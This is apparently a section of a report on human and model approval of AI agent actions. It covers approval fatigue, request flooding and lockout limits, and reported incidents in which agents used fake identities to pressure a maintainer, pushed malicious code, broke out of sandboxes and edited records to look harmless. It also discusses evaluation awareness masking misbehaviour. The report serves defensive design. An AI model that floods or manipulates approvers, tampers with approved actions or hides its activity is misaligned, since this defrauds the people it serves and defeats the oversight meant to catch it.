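*Habituation* is a weaker response to something a person has encountered repeatedly. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Brain scans also show the effect. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, 22 young adults with good computer skills viewed real Windows security warnings mixed with ordinary software screenshots. Their scans showed repetition suppression, a reduced brain response to something already seen.

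*When information security depends on font size* points out that people's habituation to familiar warnings can carry over to a new warning that resembles them. This is a problem for approval screens, which normally use the same layout every time. A request to pay a stranger's account will look much like the last fifty requests to pay real suppliers.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the permission game, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more towards the end. Wauters notes that the clock running out could also explain the later misses.

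Warnings can still interrupt a habit. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports two laboratory experiments on mobile payments in which warnings made people take longer to respond, especially when the risk was moderate. The effect was weaker at high risk, when a company would most want people to stop and think. Taking longer doesn't guarantee a better decision.

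*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Are You Sure?* with 303 participants and nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or managing an inbox. The researchers had compromised the agent that helped with each task, and participants had no reason to expect a security test. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75% had felt confident they could recognize AI risks.

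Expertise didn't reliably help. In some scenarios, technical specialists were more likely to be deceived because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to what it produced. A clerk who knows the payment system well could make the same mistake by assuming that a correctly formatted request contains the correct account.

Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because people took the warnings as a sign of honesty. The effective warnings interrupted the task and were easy to check. A warning that blocks the approval button and shows the new account number beside the old one would meet both criteria, unlike "Be careful with payments," which meets neither.

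### Asking until somebody says yes

An adversarial agent can try repeatedly to fool the person who approves its actions. Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes do this by sending login requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve". To prevent this, many login systems now use *number matching*, which requires the owner to type a short number from the login screen into the phone. An owner who didn't start the login can't see the number, so a careless tap no longer lets the attacker in.

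Number matching would help much less with an agent's requests. It works against login attacks because the attacker and the owner are looking at different screens, and because the owner wasn't trying to log in. The clerk expects the agent to request payments, and would copy a number from the screen as readily for a harmful request as for a good one. It would be better to have the clerk type the last four digits of Northgate's account number from a record that the agent can't edit, so that the gateway could compare them with the pending payment. This would take longer than a tap, so the company might reserve it for large payments and changed accounts.

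Agent frameworks offer little protection against repeated approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven runtimes, and none limited the number of requests per run. In five of them, a single model turn could leave 20 requests waiting for an answer.

ASU, the researchers' own defence, allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical requests, accepts up to six calls a minute from each session, and locks the agent out after three refusals. Flooding a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked differences succeeded every time without these limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them.

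A simple calculation shows why limits help only so much. If an approver wrongly accepts each harmful request with probability m, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With m = 0.2, twenty requests give the agent a 99% chance of success. A lockout after three refusals reduces that to 49%, which is still far too high for a payment system. The lockout limits the number of requests, n, but doesn't lower m, the chance that the human approves a bad one.

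Real decisions wouldn't be independent. After refusing two strange payments, a clerk might examine the third more closely, or might tire of checking and approve it. The simulation can't show which is more likely, and it covered only one session. A lockout is much more useful if somebody investigates the refused requests before the agent can start another session.

### Fewer requests, with better information

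Companies could reduce m by asking people for approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. On that view, a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day may be safer than one that sends five hundred.

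Yan's study shows that cutting prompts can also weaken oversight. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action.

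The rules weren't especially lax, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. But they then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups also weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group without random assignment.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated a different way of cutting prompts, using an approver who became more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. Under other assumptions about fatigue, the policies ranked differently. The company therefore needs to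 examine carefully which actions it stops asking about, since even a tired clerk might have caught some of the attacks among them.

Reviewers also refuse more harmful requests when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests with a conventional prompt and 57% when they saw the exact arguments. A full log of the agent's earlier actions, together with the user's original instructions, raised this to 68%. Adding a plain statement of the action's consequences raised it to 76%, though that improvement could be due to chance.

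With the fullest screen, a typical decision took 33 seconds, up from 16 with the conventional prompt, and people approved 86% of harmless requests, down from 92%. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests would take a clerk 55 minutes, while five would take less than three minutes. A company that wants its staff to read this much will have to send them few requests.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests sorting actions by risk, much as ASU's policy does, and adding checkpoints so people can undo mistakes they missed. The company could let the agent draft payments freely but require approval to send them.

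### A second approver

Requiring a second approval helps little when each approver misses most harmful requests. If each person misses a harmful request with probability m, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability m². Two people who each miss 20% would together miss only 4%. Anthropic's testers missed 86%, and two approvers with that miss rate would together miss about three-quarters.

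People's mistakes are often not independent either. Bybit's three signers apparently relied on the same compromised web application. Even if clerks use separate screens, each may read less carefully because someone else will also check. To get more from a second approver, the company could have one clerk read the request and the other phone Northgate about the account.

Anthropic's results also suggest that a person would add little to a model approver. The model judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers and blocked 937, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the model had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands the model missed, compared with 14% overall, so those commands seem to have been harder for the testers too. Six is a small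 number, however, and professionals reviewing their own systems might do better.

### Letting a model approve

In April 2026, the survey of 21 agent products found none that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code began using a model approver by default on several plans in August. By November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

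Models have a clear advantage in long sessions because they don't get tired. Anthropic's model blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however many prompts had come before. Models can also be very accurate when they are given the true action, as the 98% refusal rate with ASU's trusted card showed.

The model that approves actions in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the approver into a bad decision, and removed tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. This partly addresses a warning from Wang and colleagues that text capable of taking over an agent might also take over the model that judges it.

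The approving model still makes mistakes. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and it missed 17% of them. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work might not cover permanently erasing its history.

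Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the approver with artificial attacks. Anthropic made changes in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The human testers did far worse, but a model may make the same mistake every time it sees the same kind of request, and an adversarial agent that found such a mistake could exploit it repeatedly. Anthropic tuned the approver mainly to catch honest errors and excessive initiative, although it expects the same blocks to help against a misaligned model.

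After the model refuses three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. That makes sense for an honest agent that is stuck, but it would give an adversarial agent a second chance with an approver who may be much easier to fool. When nobody is available, Claude Code ends the run, which is the safer response if the agent is under suspicion.

Yan's study included a similar handover. A model approved some actions by itself and passed the rest to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For payments, a company could let the model refuse requests by itself but require a person to approve any new account.

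## Would current AI models exploit an approval window?

A model would exploit an approval window only if it had the *capability* to make a harmful change in time, the *opportunity* to reach something the approved action depends on, and the *disposition* to try. The experiments in earlier sections mostly didn't test disposition, because researchers or their scripts chose the attacks. Disposition is also the hardest of the three to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, points out that researchers testing alignment have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, while a capability test only requires them to show what it can do.

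### Capability and opportunity

An agent needs almost no capability to make some changes. If the company's agent maintains supplier records, it can change Northgate's account number with one ordinary tool call. A better design would require something much harder, such as breaking into a separate machine that stores approvals and releases payments.

The best models may now be able to do that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review and contained no planted way in, so the models had to do original security research to find one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra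 Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A payment approved on Friday evening and released on Monday morning would give an agent more than ten times that long.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Breaking in was also their assigned task, whereas a payment agent would have to break in while appearing to process invoices. A small payment gateway probably also offers fewer ways in than a company network. A company therefore can't use AISI's result to estimate how often an attack on its gateway would succeed, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an attack would fail.

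An agent's opportunity to exploit an approval window depends more on the company deploying it than on the model. The product audits didn't count how many deployed agents can alter a saved run, but a company can check whether its own agent can by listing everything the agent can write to. This is much easier than predicting what the agent will do.

### An agent that put pressure on an approver

In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) were affected.

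In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It needed a human maintainer's approval, so it created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The maintainer never approved anything, so no approval window opened. The agent was trying to influence the decision, and a digest can't protect against that. But it treated a person's approval as an obstacle to get past, and it altered a record that people were using to judge its request. An agent that does this might well use an approval window if it found one. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

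AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. In others, it misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

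Models from more than one company behave this way. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

AISI's account doesn't describe a model changing an action or its surroundings after a person approved the action. Its absence is only weak evidence about what models would do, because the tests were of hacking, not of approval queues. A real case could be easy to miss. If an agent edited a supplier's account number between a clerk's approval and the payment, the edit would look like routine maintenance, and the company might blame the loss on a mistake.

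### Reckless, but not secretive

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe.

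The two faults Anthropic identified were *biased reasoning*, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Mythos 5 showed both when it uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

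Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. To test whether this belief affected its behavior, the researchers edited the evidence and reran the model from that point. Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm when given clearer signs that the internet was real, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stating plainly what an approval covers might therefore restrain some models, but Mythos 5's persistence is a reason not to depend on it.

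Anthropic found no concealment in these incidents, no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task. In the three it studied in depth, there were no human turns between the models' actions, so the models had no approvals to exploit. The lack of concealment is reassuring about these cases, but in AISI's cases the same model tried to make its earlier activity look harmless.

An agent could misuse an approval window without having a hidden plan. Suppose the company's agent has instructions to get Northgate paid by Friday. The clerk approves the payment, but the bank rejects the account number. A reckless agent might find another number in an old email, put it in the supplier record and let the payment run, reasoning that the clerk had already agreed to pay Northgate. The agent would be trying to do its job, but it would send the money to an account the clerk had never approved.

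Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever supervises the agent. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, it misled approvers who trusted an agent's own explanation. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviors.

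Older models did better in one test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed instances. That setting is closer to ordinary office work than a hacking exercise is, but the models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, which are much less capable than current models.

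### What if the model suspects a test?

Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

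The sandbox test is more relevant to approvals than a network break-in, since an agent that comes across the payment system's password faces a similar choice. But a model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that thinks its actions are real. Suppose the model suspects a test in a fraction a of scenarios. If it misbehaves at rate t when it suspects one and at rate u when it doesn't, the rate the researchers observe is

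at + (1 − a)u.

A company cares mostly about u. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, then t = 0, and an observed rate of 3.1% means u = 3.1%/(1 − a). If a is 43%, u would be 5.4%. If a is 90%, u would be 31%, close to the figure for Mythos 5.

The value of a for the sandbox test isn't known, but 43% is a real figure from a different set of tests. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes it from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge using readings of the model's internal activity found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, so the problem is growing.

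Suspicion could also make a model behave worse, because it may think nobody will get hurt. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI scenario, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. If the same thing happened in the sandbox test, u could be lower than 3.1%. cheema complains that Anthropic estimated neither the direction nor the size of the effect, which makes the drop from 39% to 3.1% hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated.

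### METR's review of the risk

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. The company had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty.

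METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

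The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

A risk that is low because models have limited capabilities may not stay low. AISI's Zero Energy results, published six weeks later, suggest that such limits can disappear quickly, although the results concern another company's models and an attack that nobody was trying to detect. METR and Anthropic were assessing catastrophic harm, so a model could redirect supplier payments fairly often without affecting their assessment.

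### Preparing for a hostile model or for ordinary failures

Some people would design approval systems to withstand an adversarial proposer now, before anybody has caught a model tampering with an approval. An approval system may last for years, while the company replaces the model inside it every few months. Testing each new model may not give enough warning. Anthropic admits that later incidents showed more severe misalignment than its pre-release audits had revealed, and rare behavior is hard to find even with a good test. A model that tampered with one approval in a hundred would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent trials without an incident. A company that used it for 10,000 approvals a year could expect about a hundred cases of tampering. AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

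The case for starting with accidents and outside attackers is that they already cause losses. Outsiders robbed Bybit, and coding agents have damaged their users' files by mistake. Anthropic thinks the behavior in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, describes such incidents as failures of containment and argues that the cybersecurity fundamentals of the past three decades still determine how they turn out.

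Strict defences also have drawbacks. For example, agents failed some ordinary tasks under AID-Guard's strictest rule. A company that spent its whole budget on the enforcement point would also remain exposed to an easier attack, because a hostile agent could simply ask a clerk who approves too readily.

I'd put more weight on the second argument if the two threats required different defences, but most of the useful ones serve both.

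| Defence | Accidents and outsiders | Adversarial proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Blocks a call that a bug or an intruder has altered | Blocks an altered call if the agent can't reach the enforcement point |
| Trusted rendering | Shows the clerk a wrong account number, whoever supplied it | Also stops the agent from wording the request to mislead |
| Final check of the facts | Catches a supplier record that changed after approval | Misses a change the agent made before it proposed the payment |
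| Shorter window | Leaves less time for an unlucky coincidence | Helps little, because the agent can prepare and act quickly |
| Notices to the agent | Help an honest agent stop when an approval lapses | Don't help, because the agent can ignore them |
| Filtering hostile text | Prevents some takeovers by outsiders | Doesn't help if the model's own objectives are the problem |

A company that takes prompt injection seriously already has good reason to keep payment credentials and approval records out of the agent's reach, whatever it believes about misalignment.

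The threats differ more in how long they last. An outsider usually controls an agent only briefly, so checking for edits made during the same session might catch the attack. A misaligned model could make its edit weeks before an invoice arrived, so the company would need to know who last changed the account number.
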